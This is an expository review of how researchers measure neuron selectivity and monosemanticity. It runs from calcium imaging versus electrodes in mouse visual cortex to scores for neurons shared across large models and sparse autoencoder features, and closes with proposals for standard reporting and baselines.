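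They also removed electrode recordings that probably mixed spikes from several neurons. A neuron cannot fire again immediately after a spike, so two spikes too close together must come from different cells. Neurons with no such pairs of spikes gave the best match on both measures. A mixed recording makes a neuron look more responsive and less selective because it adds a neighbour's responses to the neuron's own.

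| Step | Gap in responsiveness | Gap in selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Matching layers | hardly changed | hardly changed |
| Matching running | hardly changed | hardly changed |
| Converting spikes to simulated calcium signals | hardly changed | 0.41 to 0.14 for drifting gratings |
| Keeping only the most active imaged neurons | mostly closed | wider |
| Keeping only the cleanest electrode recordings | mostly closed | somewhat narrower |

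Even with the last two steps added to the conversion, imaged neurons remained more selective, and the gap was larger for static gratings, photographs and films than for drifting gratings. Siegle and colleagues suggest that some mixed recordings went undetected, or that calcium levels reflect more than a neuron's spikes. Another possibility is that inserting a probe temporarily makes the neurons around it more active.

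In an earlier study, *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology* (2020), Wei, Lin and colleagues also found that selectivity differed between spikes and fluorescence. Converting spikes into simulated fluorescence made the two methods more alike in their data too.

### Why the preferred stimuli agreed

The two methods gave similar distributions of preferred direction, orientation and speed. This can happen even when they give different measures of selectivity. For example, a neuron might fire four spikes for stripes moving upwards and one for each of seven other directions, which gives a lifetime sparseness of 0.39. If the calcium signal grows with the square of the number of spikes, the responses become 16 and 1, and lifetime sparseness rises to 0.86. The preferred direction is still upwards, because squaring doesn't change the order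 of the responses.

The real conversion is more complicated, because a burst counts for more than the same number of isolated spikes. Even so, only 14 percent of neurons changed their preferred temporal frequency (the number of stripes that pass a point each second). The test for responsiveness also depends on rank order, because it is based on whether a trial ranks above 95 percent of the grey-screen intervals. This helps explain why the conversion changed selectivity so much and responsiveness so little.

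Preferences are less stable when researchers change which neurons they include. In *The Effect of Inclusion Criteria on the Functional Properties Reported*, Mesa, Waters and de Vries (2021) took the criteria for responsive neurons from five published imaging studies and applied them to the same 16,923 neurons from the Allen Institute. The criteria selected between 6 and 95 percent of the neurons. One criterion selected 44 percent of neurons in its original study but only 6 percent here, while another selected 41 percent originally and 95 percent here.

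Mesa and colleagues' choice of which neurons to include changed the average preferred temporal frequency enough to alter the ranking of the visual areas. Areas AL and PM differed when the analysis included only the most reliable tenth of neurons, but not when it included all of them. Orientation selectivity changed least. The agreement between electrodes and imaging is good evidence that the recording method does not distort preferences much, but two studies can still disagree about preferences if they select different neurons.

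### Comparisons since 2021

Siegle and colleagues expected denser probes to show how much bias comes from the neurons that electrodes miss. Ye, Shelton and colleagues built such a probe, with contacts 6 micrometres apart (*Ultra-high-density Neuropixels probes improve detection and identification in neuronal recordings*, 2025). They recorded from mouse visual cortex, then blurred the signals to simulate what the older probe would have recorded from the same spikes. The denser probe found more than twice as many neurons with reliable visual responses, or 1.7 times as many among well-isolated neurons.

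This confirms that the older probe missed many neurons, but not that it inflated the share that respond. It would inflate that share only if it missed unresponsive neurons at a higher rate than responsive ones, and counting only the responsive neurons cannot show whether it did.

*Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex* (2023) reports a larger share of responsive neurons with imaging than with electrodes, the opposite of what Siegle and colleagues found. Of 2,120 imaged neurons, 1,689 (80 percent) responded to gratings, compared with 72 of 114 electrode recordings (63 percent). This does not refute Siegle and colleagues, because the samples were not matched. The electrode sample included small clusters of several neurons and left out recordings with fewer than 0.3 spikes per second in response to the stimuli. The result does show that researchers cannot assume electrodes will always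 find a larger share of responsive neurons.

Newer proteins may reduce the bias of imaging, as Siegle and colleagues hoped. *Bicistronic Expression of a High-Performance Calcium Indicator and Opsin for All-Optical Stimulation* (2023) reports that 913 of 1,046 V1 neurons (87 percent) responded to gratings when imaged with one of these proteins, jGCaMP8s. But the study used a t-test instead of the 25 percent rule and had no electrode recordings for comparison, so the high share could come from the protein, the test or both.

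The share can also differ between two kinds of electrode. In the face-selective areas of monkeys, *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* reports a lower percentage of face-selective cells with Neuropixels probes than earlier studies found with single tungsten electrodes. The newer probes, which can record from 384 contacts at once, probably gave a lower percentage because they pick up many nearby neurons, including smaller ones.

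## Large models: counts of shared neurons and scores of monosemanticity

Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network, but a large language model can have two million of them, and no list of classes exists to score them against. Some researchers therefore count the neurons that recur in separately trained models. Others test whether the inputs that activate a unit have something in common. They call a unit monosemantic if it responds to one coherent concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones, but they measure this in incompatible ways.

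### Neurons that recur across models

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) measured how the number of neurons shared between models changes with model size. They ran the same text or images through two models and compared the neurons in their MLP layers. These are the fully connected layers in each block of a transformer, the design behind most large language models. They calculated the correlation between the activations of every pair of neurons, one from each model. A pair counts as shared if each neuron is the other's closest match. If neuron 5 in model A correlates best with neuron 9 in model B, but neuron 9 correlates better with neuron 12 in model A, then 5 and 9 are not a shared pair.

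The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5 families. They ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters (learned weights), or 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The vision models came from the OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio families and had 80 million to 5 billion parameters. The researchers matched each vision model with an image generator of similar size.

In both kinds of model, the number of shared neurons follows a power law:

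shared neurons = c × N^α

Here N is the average number of neurons in the two models, c is a constant, and α is between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones (10^0.6 ≈ 4.0), so their share of all neurons falls to 40 percent of its former value. The language models span a fiftyfold range in number of neurons, over which the count rises about tenfold and the share falls to about a fifth. Whether larger models have "more" shared neurons therefore depends on whether one reports the count or the share, even when the matching rule is the same.

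The rule sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons can match even if they are only weakly correlated. To check whether the rule itself produced the trend, Dravid and colleagues applied the rule to untrained networks and found few matches and no consistent change with size. They also scrambled the order of one trained model's activations, so that the two models' responses no longer came from the same inputs. This left only 20 to 100 matches, again without the trend. The growth in matches among trained models therefore reflects learned responses, not just a larger pool of candidates.

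The one-to-one rule could still lower the share in large models. If a large model had two nearly identical neurons for the same concept, only one could match a given neuron in the other model. When Dravid and colleagues relaxed the rule to accept neurons among each other's k closest matches, they found more pairs, but the exponents stayed in a narrow range below 1. The rule affects the count more than the comparison between sizes, much as Zhou, Bau and colleagues found for their detector cut-off.

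The choice of images also affects which neurons count as shared. For two vision models, generated images gave 93 percent as many pairs as real ones, and the two sets of pairs had an intersection over union of about 0.8, so about 86 of every 100 pairs found with real images reappeared with generated ones. The trend does not hold for every model family, since DINOv3, whose training adds constraints on the intermediate layers, shows no clear power law.

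Dravid and colleagues explain the slow growth with a mathematical model in which patterns in the data compete for neurons. The pattern of rank r has an importance of r^(−β), where β is greater than 1, and s_r is how cleanly a single neuron represents it. The network maximises

Σ r^(−β) × log(1 + s_r)

while the sum of all s_r stays within a budget proportional to N. Because of the logarithm, making an already clean neuron cleaner brings less and less benefit. In the solution, only the most important patterns get clean neurons, and their number grows as N^(1/β). An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of 1.67, but this is not a test of the model, because one can choose β to fit. A better test is its prediction that shared neurons become more selective as models grow, while the rest become less so.

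### Are the shared neurons more selective?

To test this in language models, Dravid and colleagues measured each neuron's effect on the output. A neuron has a set of outgoing weights, and each token in the vocabulary (a word or part of a word) has a vector that helps determine how likely the model is to produce it. They calculated the cosine between the neuron's weights and every token's vector, then the excess kurtosis of these cosines:

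excess kurtosis = (mean of (x − μ)⁴) / σ⁴ − 3

The excess kurtosis of a neuron's effects on output tokens is 0 when those effects are normally distributed and high when a few tokens stand far apart from the rest. Unlike the class selectivity index or precision, it does not use the neuron's responses to inputs. A neuron could respond only to French text and still have a low kurtosis if it slightly promotes thousands of tokens.

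A higher kurtosis does not always mean that fewer tokens have unusually high cosines. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and nearly all the cosines follow a normal distribution. If one token's cosine lies 10 standard deviations above the mean of the others, the excess kurtosis is about 0.2. If 50 tokens have cosines that high, it is about 7.7.

For vision models, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated a neuron most, with maps of where the neuron responded, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement on whether a single visual feature explained them all. They did this for five sets of 100 shared neurons and five sets of 100 other neurons at each model size.

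The judge could accept textures and patterns such as stripes, which Gale and colleagues told their participants not to count, so the two studies' rates of "interpretable" units are not comparable. GPT-5.4 also judged fewer neurons monosemantic when it saw more images, although the gap between shared neurons and the rest stayed about the same.

To validate the judge, GPT-5.4, Dravid and colleagues had it predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron. It was right 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Five of the images came next in how strongly they activated the neuron, and five came from the weaker half, so the test left out the harder cases in between. The test also did not check whether GPT-5.4's yes-or-no answers were correct, only whether it could work out what a neuron responds to.

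The results agree with the prediction in both kinds of model. As size increases, mean kurtosis rises for shared neurons and stays near zero for the rest. The share of neurons judged monosemantic rises for shared neurons and falls for the rest. These results show that the gap between the two groups widens on each measure, but not that it widens by the same amount, or that language models are more monosemantic than vision models. Dravid and colleagues treat the measures as indicators of relative trends. They note that a unit that responds to cats and dogs is monosemantic if the concept is "mammal" but polysemantic if the concepts are species.

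The shared neurons' average score may have risen partly because of a change in which neurons qualify as shared, as with the face units that Baek and colleagues counted. If selectivity scores are normally distributed and the shared neurons are the highest-scoring ones, a fall in their share from 10 to 4 percent would raise their mean from 1.8 to 2.2 standard deviations above the network's mean, even if no neuron's score changed. The mean of the other neurons would also rise slightly, so this effect cannot explain why their scores fell.

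The trend also does not show that the average neuron becomes more selective. If the proportion of shared neurons fell from 10 to 4 percent, their mean kurtosis rose from 2 to 4, and the mean kurtosis of the other neurons fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the mean for the whole network would fall from 0.38 to 0.26.

An experiment with computer code gives stronger evidence about one neuron. Dravid and colleagues used a language model to label neurons in Pythia-6.9B from the 20 passages that activated them most. They chose one shared neuron and one other neuron from the same layer, both labelled as responding to JavaScript, and used each to rank functions written in six programming languages. JavaScript made up about 6 percent of the text in the collection, and they kept that same share from the top of each ranking.

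The shared neuron's selection had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.98. The other neuron's scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for a random selection. The shared neuron easily meets Gale and colleagues' suggested moderate standard for a detector. But both neurons had received a JavaScript label, so the 20 strongest passages were not enough to tell a nearly perfect detector from a very poor one.

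### Features from sparse autoencoders

A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept corresponds to a combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to find such combinations. Its encoder turns a layer's activations v into a longer list of numbers, called features, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the original activations as v̂. Training minimises

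loss = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ × (sum of the features' activations)

The second term, with weight λ, favours few active features. Some versions instead keep only the k largest. For example, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, turn the 64 numbers that a model uses to describe each 10-metre square of land into 1,024 features, of which 16 are active on average.

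This loss does not require a feature to correspond to a concept that people recognise. The features are also unlabelled, and there can be thousands of them. Researchers therefore want a score that measures how coherent each feature is without manual inspection.

### Scoring the similarity of images

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, score a feature by how similar the images that activate it are. They pass every image through a separate image encoder, DINOv2, which turns it into a vector. The similarity of two images, s, is the cosine between their vectors. They rescale the feature's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, and weight each pair of images by the product of its two rescaled activations, w:

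score = Σ (w × s) / Σ w

As printed in the preprint, the formula divides by the number of pairs. A feature active for 1 percent of images could then score at most 0.0001, so the reported scores near 1 must come from dividing by the total weight instead. This also fits the paper's description of a weighted average.

In a 1,000-question test, people compared two sets of strongly activating images and chose the more coherent one. Their choices matched the score 79 percent of the time. Agreement was 94 percent when the two scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, and 56 percent when they differed by less than 0.1.

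Weak activations can greatly affect the score if there are many of them. The invented unit from the first section gives 10 for ten images of class A, 0 for the other 90 images of that class and 0.1 for the 900 images outside it. Assume a similarity of 0.8 between images of the same class and 0.05 between images of different classes. The ten strong images form 45 pairs with each other, each with a weight of 1. They also form 9,000 pairs with outside images, each with a weight of 0.01, for a total weight of 90. The unit's score is therefore only 0.26. If the outside images gave 0 instead of 0.1, the score would be 0.80, even though the strongest images would be the same.

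The range of activations also matters in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which tests an easily computed substitute for monosemanticity scores. The substitute combines the share of dead features, sparsity and reconstruction error. Its rank correlation with monosemanticity was 0.71 for the strongest activations but only 0.36 for the full range.

The rescaling also puts ordinary neurons at a disadvantage when they are compared with autoencoder features. A neuron's activations can be negative, in which case rescaling turns an activation of 0 into a positive number. In the five layers of CLIP that Pach and colleagues tested, no original neuron scored above 0.01. In one type of autoencoder, the best features scored between 0.57 and 0.73 when there were as many features as neurons in the layer, and 1.00 when there were 64 times as many.

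Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 for ten images of parrots, −1 for ten other images and 0 for 980 more. After rescaling, the 980 images all have an activation of 0.5 and dominate the score, which is 0.05 with the similarities assumed above. Setting the negative activations to 0 before rescaling would raise the score to 0.80. The gap between neurons and features may therefore overstate how much more coherent the features' strongest images are. The figures are also the highest scores in each layer, so a larger autoencoder has more chances to produce a high score.

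### A score without its scale

A feature whose activations are unrelated to image content scores about the average similarity of any two images in the set, which depends on the encoder. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, report averages of 0.07 for DINOv3, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.52 for CLIP. A score of 0.5 is therefore far above chance with DINOv3 but slightly below it with CLIP. When they scored the same features with all three encoders, CLIP consistently gave the highest values and DINOv3 the lowest.

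The problem is clearest when researchers apply the score to another kind of data. In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) trained an autoencoder with 50 features on a system that recommends clothes. To compute the score, they replaced the image encoder with the 20 numbers the recommender had learned for each item from customers' ratings. The features scored between about 0.075 and 0.201.

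These values can't be meaningfully compared with the higher ones reported for CLIP (0.57 to 1.00), because the two studies measure similarity in different spaces and the CLIP values are maxima. Even within the recommender, the range is hard to interpret without the average similarity of two random items. If that average were 0.07, the lowest-scoring features would be close to chance and the highest clearly above it, but if it were 0.15, many features would be less coherent than a random selection.

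Alfasi and colleagues also chose the autoencoder's settings to maximise the mean score, and they measured similarity using the same numbers they had trained the autoencoder on. A high score therefore shows that a feature selects items the recommender treats as similar, but a person might not group those items under one concept.

A language model labelled one feature, N3, as women's apparel, but N3 scored only 0.076 because the items that activated it were spread widely across the recommender's space. Alfasi and colleagues conclude that the score and the label measure different aspects of coherence. N3 could be a good detector of a broad category, but a feature that responds to several unrelated categories could also score this low.

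### Scoring the overlap of active features

Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs neither labels nor an outside encoder, the Tversky monosemanticity score. They first calculate each feature's mean activation over the training data and count the feature as active for a test image only if it exceeds that mean. This makes every activation either 1 or 0. The similarity of two images is then the intersection over union of their active features:

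overlap = shared / (shared + only in the first + only in the second)

If one image activates "wings", "beak", "feathers" and "sky", and another activates "wings", "beak", "feathers" and "branch", the images share three of five features, so the overlap is 0.6. The score of the "wings" feature is the average overlap across at most 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of images that activate it.

The idea is that a feature for one concept tends to be active in similar contexts. This works well for a wings feature but less well for a "red" feature, which might be active for cars, apples and dresses and could get a low score even if it responds to exactly one property. The image-similarity score has the same weakness if its encoder is more sensitive to objects than to colours.

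The lowest possible score also depends on how many features are active. Two images that activate "wings" always share at least that feature. If each image activates ten features and "wings" is the only one they share, the overlap is 1/19, or 0.053. With 64 features per image, it is 1/127, or 0.008. Filus and Pokuciński found higher scores in one type of autoencoder when it kept only ten features per image. The higher minimum could account for some of this difference, even if the features are no more coherent.

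They also compared both scores on the same features. For each base model (the model whose activations the autoencoder rebuilds), they trained 18 autoencoders and calculated the rank correlation between the two scores. The base model also served as the encoder for the image-similarity score.

| Base model | Average similarity of two images | Correlation between the two scores |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.07 | 0.50 to 0.93 |
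| BLIP2 | 0.33 | 0.62 to 0.82 |
| CLIP | 0.52 | 0.22 to 0.90 |

Filus and Pokuciński attribute the weaker agreement for CLIP to its high average similarity. That cannot be the whole explanation, because adding the same amount to every score would not change the ranking of the features. For CLIP, the number of features that an autoencoder keeps per image during training seems to matter more. The autoencoder with the lowest correlation, 0.22, kept an average of ten features, while one that kept 64 but had otherwise the same settings had a correlation of 0.90. The autoencoder that kept ten also represented CLIP's activations poorly. A simple classifier identified 60 percent of images from its features, compared with 90 percent from CLIP's own activations.

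As a practical test, they deleted the features a classifier relied on most for a given class, measured the drop in accuracy for that class, and checked whether autoencoders with higher mean scores had larger drops. When one feature was deleted, the correlation between the drop and the mean Tversky score was 0.84 for DINOv3, 0.78 for CLIP and 0.72 for BLIP2. The correlation with the mean image-similarity score was higher for DINOv3 (0.88) and BLIP2 (0.82) but lower for CLIP (0.72).

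Sparsity could explain part of both sets of correlations. Deleting a feature removes more of the classifier's information when few features are active for an image than when many are. Having few active features also raises the minimum Tversky score.

### Scoring the energy from one cluster

Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, use the term "monosemanticity score" for yet another quantity. They trained small networks on artificial data with 25 clusters and scored ordinary neurons instead of autoencoder features. The score is the share of a neuron's activation energy, or mean squared activation, that comes from one cluster c:

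M = (energy in cluster c) / (sum of the energies in all clusters)

A neuron that responds equally to all 25 clusters scores 1/25, or 0.04. The researchers calculated the score only for specialised neurons, whose incoming weights point mainly in the directions that matter for a single cluster. The table shows the results for four activation functions, with 4,096 neurons per network. The counts of neurons scoring above 1/2 are approximate because they come from multiplying the published averages.

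| Activation function | Active neurons | Specialised, share of active | Mean score, specialised | Number above 1/2 | Share of active above 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 0.65 | 401 | 10% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 0.44 | 153 | 36% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 0.95 | 172 | 42% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 0.67 | 103 | 41% |

The ReLU network has by far the most neurons above 1/2 but the smallest share among active neurons. It also has a higher mean score than the GELU network, because the mean leaves out the 84 percent of active ReLU neurons that are not specialised. The choice of figure could therefore change which network appears more monosemantic.

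The cut-off of 1/2 is also harder to reach with more clusters. If a neuron gives the same response a to every input in its own cluster and b to every other input, then with K equally large clusters

M = a² / (a² + (K − 1) × b²)

To reach 1/2, a must be √(K − 1) times b. This factor is 3 with ten clusters, 4.9 with 25 and about 32 with 1,000.

Squaring the activations makes weak responses count for very little. With the ten classes as clusters, the invented unit has an energy of 10 in class A and 0.01 in each of the others, so it scores 0.99, compared with 0.26 on the image-similarity score. It has no Tversky score, because that score depends on which other features are active.

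| Measure | What it quantifies | What it needs besides the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | how far some tokens stand out in a neuron's effect on the output | the vectors of all tokens |
| Yes-or-no judgement | whether the strongest images seem to share one visual feature | a judging model |
| Image-similarity score | how alike the activating images are | an image encoder |
| Tversky score | how many active features the activating images share | the rest of the autoencoder |
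| Energy share | how much of the squared activation comes from one cluster | known clusters |

### Features that match no known concept

Benson and colleagues compared features with published maps, which they grouped into 20 concepts such as water and cropland. A feature matches a concept if its AUC for at least one of the concept's classes is 0.65 or higher, or 0.35 or lower. Low values count because a feature can indicate a class by being inactive. In one set of satellite data, 88 percent of features matched at most one concept, whereas the original dimensions matched a median of 12. But most of the features matched none, so the share that matched exactly one is smaller than 88 percent.

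Sparse features have difficulty reaching this cut-off. If a feature is active for a share h of a class and for nothing else, ties at zero limit its AUC to

AUC = 0.5 + h / 2

To match a concept, a feature therefore needs to be active for at least 30 percent of the class. The average feature is active for 16/1,024, or 1.6 percent, of all pixels. If a class covers 10 percent of pixels, the average feature can be active for at most 16 percent of that class, which limits its AUC to 0.58. So a feature that responds only to one kind of cropland could match no concept, even if an expert would easily recognise what it detects.

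A control experiment supports the view that sparsity causes the low number of matches. Benson and colleagues trained a version of the autoencoder in which the decoder kept its random starting weights and only the encoder learned. Its features also matched far fewer concepts than the original dimensions did. The fully trained autoencoders reconstructed the satellite data better, leaving an eighth as much of the variance unexplained.

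## Proposals for standard reporting

Gale and colleagues compared selectivity measures in AlexNet and called for a standard set, so that researchers could compare networks with different designs and tasks. Others have proposed changes to how studies measure selectivity and what they conclude from it. None of these proposals seems to have become general practice, since papers from 2025 and 2026 still use "monosemanticity score" for different quantities.

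### What researchers have proposed

Gale and colleagues recommend signal-detection measures such as maximum informedness, together with a plot of every response. In their jitterplots, each point is one image. Its horizontal position is the unit's activation, and its height is arbitrary, which keeps the points from piling up. The plot for the Monarch butterfly unit shows how widely the unit's responses to butterflies vary. Gale and colleagues also published their code and the recorded activations, so anyone can apply a different measure to the same responses.

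Martin wants a measure that gives its top score only to a perfect unit, one with the highest possible activation for every member of a class and the lowest for everything else. His sum of maximum informedness and B-sel is a step towards that. Until a better measure exists, he suggests that researchers explain how they handle units that rarely respond, units that switch off for a class, and classes of unequal size.

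Classes can end up unequal in size even when the data set is balanced. Martin scored only the items that a network had classified correctly, so the classes for his perfect OFF unit ranged from 403 to 942 items. Nine classes activated the unit equally, but the largest counted as the favoured class under the index, because excluding more active items lowers the mean of the rest.

Lado and Dobs warn against relying on any single measure and report four side by side. Reporting several measures shows how much a conclusion depends on the measure, but it can leave the reader with four answers. It works better if researchers say beforehand which measure is relevant to their claim.

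In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) want researchers to state a hypothesis together with the result that would refute it. They also warn that pictures of single units encourage three unchecked assumptions: that the picture represents the unit's behaviour, that the unit is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that the unit is typical of the network.

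Their warning also applies to plots of responses, because researchers can't inspect every unit in a large network and may pick the clearest examples. Martin plotted nine of his 9,547 units, chosen to show where the measures go wrong. That suits his purpose, but plots chosen this way would be a poor guide to the typical unit. Plotting a random sample, or the units at fixed percentiles of the score, would keep researchers from picking examples by hand.

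Martin's thesis includes the kind of test that Leavitt and Morcos want. If a unit mainly contributes to recognizing the class it is most selective for, silencing it should reduce performance on that class most. In a small convolutional network with ten image classes, silencing had this effect for only 17 to 20 percent of the active units, depending on the selectivity measure.

He then trained a classifier to predict the worst-hit class from all ten of a unit's selectivity scores. It was right for 23 to 32 percent of units, compared with 10 percent for random guessing and 48 percent for a constant guess, which always names the class that was most often the worst hit. When he instead measured damage by each class's share of the total loss, the classifier was right for 33 to 42 percent of units and the constant guess for 26 percent. Whether selectivity predicts the worst-hit class therefore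 depends on how damage is defined, and neither result would be clear without the constant guess.

A fully testable claim would need a stable unit, predictable effects from intervening on it, and clear criteria for failure. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that research based on interventions comes closer to this standard, but its hypotheses are still only weakly to moderately falsifiable.

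*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes that researchers in any area of interpretability state the question their explanation is meant to answer, report the uncertainty, and compare the result with one from a network known to lack the mechanism. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analysis found "responses" in its brain because it did not correct for the number of tests.

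### The share of units above every cut-off

Researchers can avoid depending on one cut-off by plotting the share of units that reach each possible value c:

S(c) = (units with a score of at least c) / (all units examined)

Suppose a layer has five units with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The share of units scoring at or above the cut-off is 100% for cut-offs up to 0.2, then 80% up to 0.4, 40% up to 0.7, 20% up to 0.9, and 0% beyond that. A reader who prefers a cut-off of 0.5 can see that two of the five units pass it, even if the paper uses 0.75.

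The same curve contains the mean. For scores between 0 and 1, the mean equals the area under the curve:

0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52

The five scores also add up to 2.6, so their mean is 0.52. The median is 0.4, where the curve falls below one half. Readers can therefore use both a paper that reports means and one that reports counts.

If the curves of two networks cross, their ranking by count reverses at that cut-off. A logarithmic vertical axis makes differences among rare units visible, such as 0.003 versus 0.02 percent of units, which would look the same on a linear scale. Separate curves for each layer and training run would show whether a difference between networks is larger than the variation within them.

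Martin's results show why the full distribution is useful. In his table, he reports a mean selectivity index of 0.70 for the Fashion-MNIST units, but in his significance tests he reports a median of 0.08. The two figures can't describe the same scores with the same weighting. If half of the units scored 0.08 or less and all the others scored 1, the mean would be at most 0.54. He probably weighted each network equally for the mean and each unit equally for the median, but readers have to work this out for themselves.

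The curve does not make different measures comparable, and it has every fault of the underlying score. A curve for the selectivity index on ten classes still cannot be compared with one for 1,000 classes.

### Baselines

A selectivity score means little unless the reader knows what an unselective unit would score. One way to find out is to shuffle the labels at random among the images, keeping the class sizes the same, then choose each unit's favoured class again and recalculate its score. Repeating this many times shows the range of scores that chance produces.

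If a unit's activations are unrelated to ten equally large classes, its maximum informedness will still typically be about 0.12 with 100 images per class and nearly 0.4 with ten images per class. A score of 0.4 could therefore be strong evidence of selectivity in a large test set but no evidence in a small one.

If a unit's selectivity score is higher with the true labels than with shuffled ones, its activations are related to the classes, but the network may not have learned that relation. Units with random weights can respond to brightness or edges, which often differ between classes. The face units in untrained AlexNets, for example, passed a significance test, so they would probably also score higher with the true labels. The baseline for learning is therefore an untrained network of the same design, tested on the same images.

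An untrained baseline depends on how the researcher sets the random weights. Martin's untrained recurrent networks averaged 20.5, 7.1 or 0.3 word-selective units across both vocabularies and all list lengths, depending on which of three common methods he used. A fair baseline has to set its weights by the same method as the trained network's starting weights.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests further comparisons, such as randomising only one block of layers or using a partly trained network. Each tests something different. Randomising one block, for instance, tests whether the result depends on what that block has learned.

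A formula can also provide a baseline. *Towards Interpretable Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* divides distances into 64 ranges and assumes that a unit's average responses to them are random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and some maximum. The highest of the 64 will be close to that maximum and the others will average about half of it, so

expected index ≈ (1 − 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 1/3

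On test images, the two main networks in the study had mean indices of 0.43 and 0.47, slightly above the baseline.

The expected index depends heavily on what is assumed about the activations. If the 64 averages followed an exponential distribution, with many low values and a few high ones, the expected index would be about 0.65, well above the values for both networks. If the response to each pixel were pure noise, the averages over many thousands of pixels would be nearly equal and the index would be close to 0. Shuffling takes more computation than a formula, but it uses the unit's real activations and requires no guess about their distribution.

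### Choosing the favoured class on separate data

Most selectivity scores use the same images twice, first to find the class a unit responds to most and then to measure how selective the unit is for that class. This biases the score upwards, because the class with the highest average response probably leads partly by chance. Researchers can remove the bias by choosing the class on one half of the images and computing the score on the other.

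Suppose that a unit's true mean activation is 1 for each of four classes, and that the images in each half happen to give these averages:

| Class | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.8 | 1.0 |

In the first half, class A has the highest mean, 1.3, and the other three classes average 0.9, so the index is 0.4 / 2.2, or 0.18. In the second half, class A averages 0.9 and the others 1.03, so the index is −0.07. Over many such units, the second-half index would average about 0, the correct value for a unit with no preference. The first-half index can never be negative, so its average is too high.

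The bias grows with the number of classes and shrinks with the number of images. If an unselective unit's activations have a standard deviation equal to their mean, then with 1,000 classes and 50 images per class, its highest class mean will be about 46 percent above the true mean by chance, which gives an index of 0.19. With 1,300 images per class, the index would be only 0.04. Units that respond rarely have noisier class means and so a larger bias, so a difference between two layers could partly reflect how often their units are silent.

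Splitting the data makes each score less precise, because it rests on half as many images. Swapping the halves and averaging the two scores recovers much of the lost precision. If the measure uses an activation threshold, the researcher should choose that on the first half as well. The favoured class does not need to be chosen this way when it is fixed in advance, as with the face selectivity index. But if a study selects the most face-selective units and reports their average score, it should select them on the first half and score them on the second.

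None of the proposals for selectivity measures above includes this step. The principle is familiar from brain imaging. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that analyses in that field that were not independent produced correlations that were far too large.

### What a paper needs to state

The table lists what readers need to compare selectivity results. Items marked "Inference" follow from the cases in earlier sections, but none of the named papers recommends them in this form.

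| Item | What to state | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | neuron, single position, whole channel or feature | inference from the results of Lado and Dobs |
| Pooling | how a grid of activations becomes one number | inference from the same results |
| Inputs | which images or texts, and which ones the study excluded | inference |
| Classes | how many, and how many items in each after exclusions | Martin for balance; inference for number |
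| Inactive units | whether silent units count as 0 or drop out, and how the study handles rarely active ones | Martin for rarely active units; inference for silent ones |
| Measure | the exact formula, and the result on at least one other measure | Lado and Dobs for several measures; inference for the formula |
| Cut-off | the value and the reason for it | inference from Martin's criticism of arbitrary cut-offs |
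| Distribution | the share of units above every cut-off, by layer | inference |
| Baseline | the score from shuffled labels, an untrained network or a formula | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* for untrained networks; inference for the rest |

A single sentence can hold much of the information needed to compare selectivity results. "Two-thirds of the units in fc7 are selective" can't be compared with other results because it omits the measure, the cut-off and the dataset. A usable version would be "Of 2,239 randomly sampled units in fc7, 1,487 had a class selectivity index above 0.9 on 721,536 correctly classified images from 1,000 classes." This still omits the distribution of scores, the baseline and the reason for the cut-off, but it includes the number of classes, which matters because an index of 0.9 is easy to reach with 1,000 classes.

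### Objections to a standard

Different questions need different measures. Precision is useful for finding out what a strong activation indicates, and B-sel for finding localist units, while a measure designed for units that switch on can miss a perfectly selective unit that switches off instead. A single compulsory measure would therefore give misleading answers to some questions. This is a good argument against replacing all the measures with one, but not against reporting a shared measure alongside the one that fits the question, or against the other proposals in the list.

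Researchers who want to change selectivity during training need a penalty that changes smoothly with the weights, because training uses the gradient of the loss. Maximum informedness and precision depend on which images are above a threshold, so a tiny change in the weights usually leaves both the same. The class selectivity index changes smoothly, which makes it convenient as a penalty even where it measures detection poorly.

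*Towards Interpretable Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* reports that directly rewarding a higher selectivity index during training left some units unresponsive to every distance, because the range of distances a unit favoured could change from one batch of training images to the next. One network reached a mean index of 0.74 on the training images but only 0.60 on test images. When the researchers assigned each unit a range in advance, the index on test images was 0.75.

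A study that trains a network to score high on one selectivity measure should report a different measure, because the network will tend to score high on the first whether or not its units have become better detectors.

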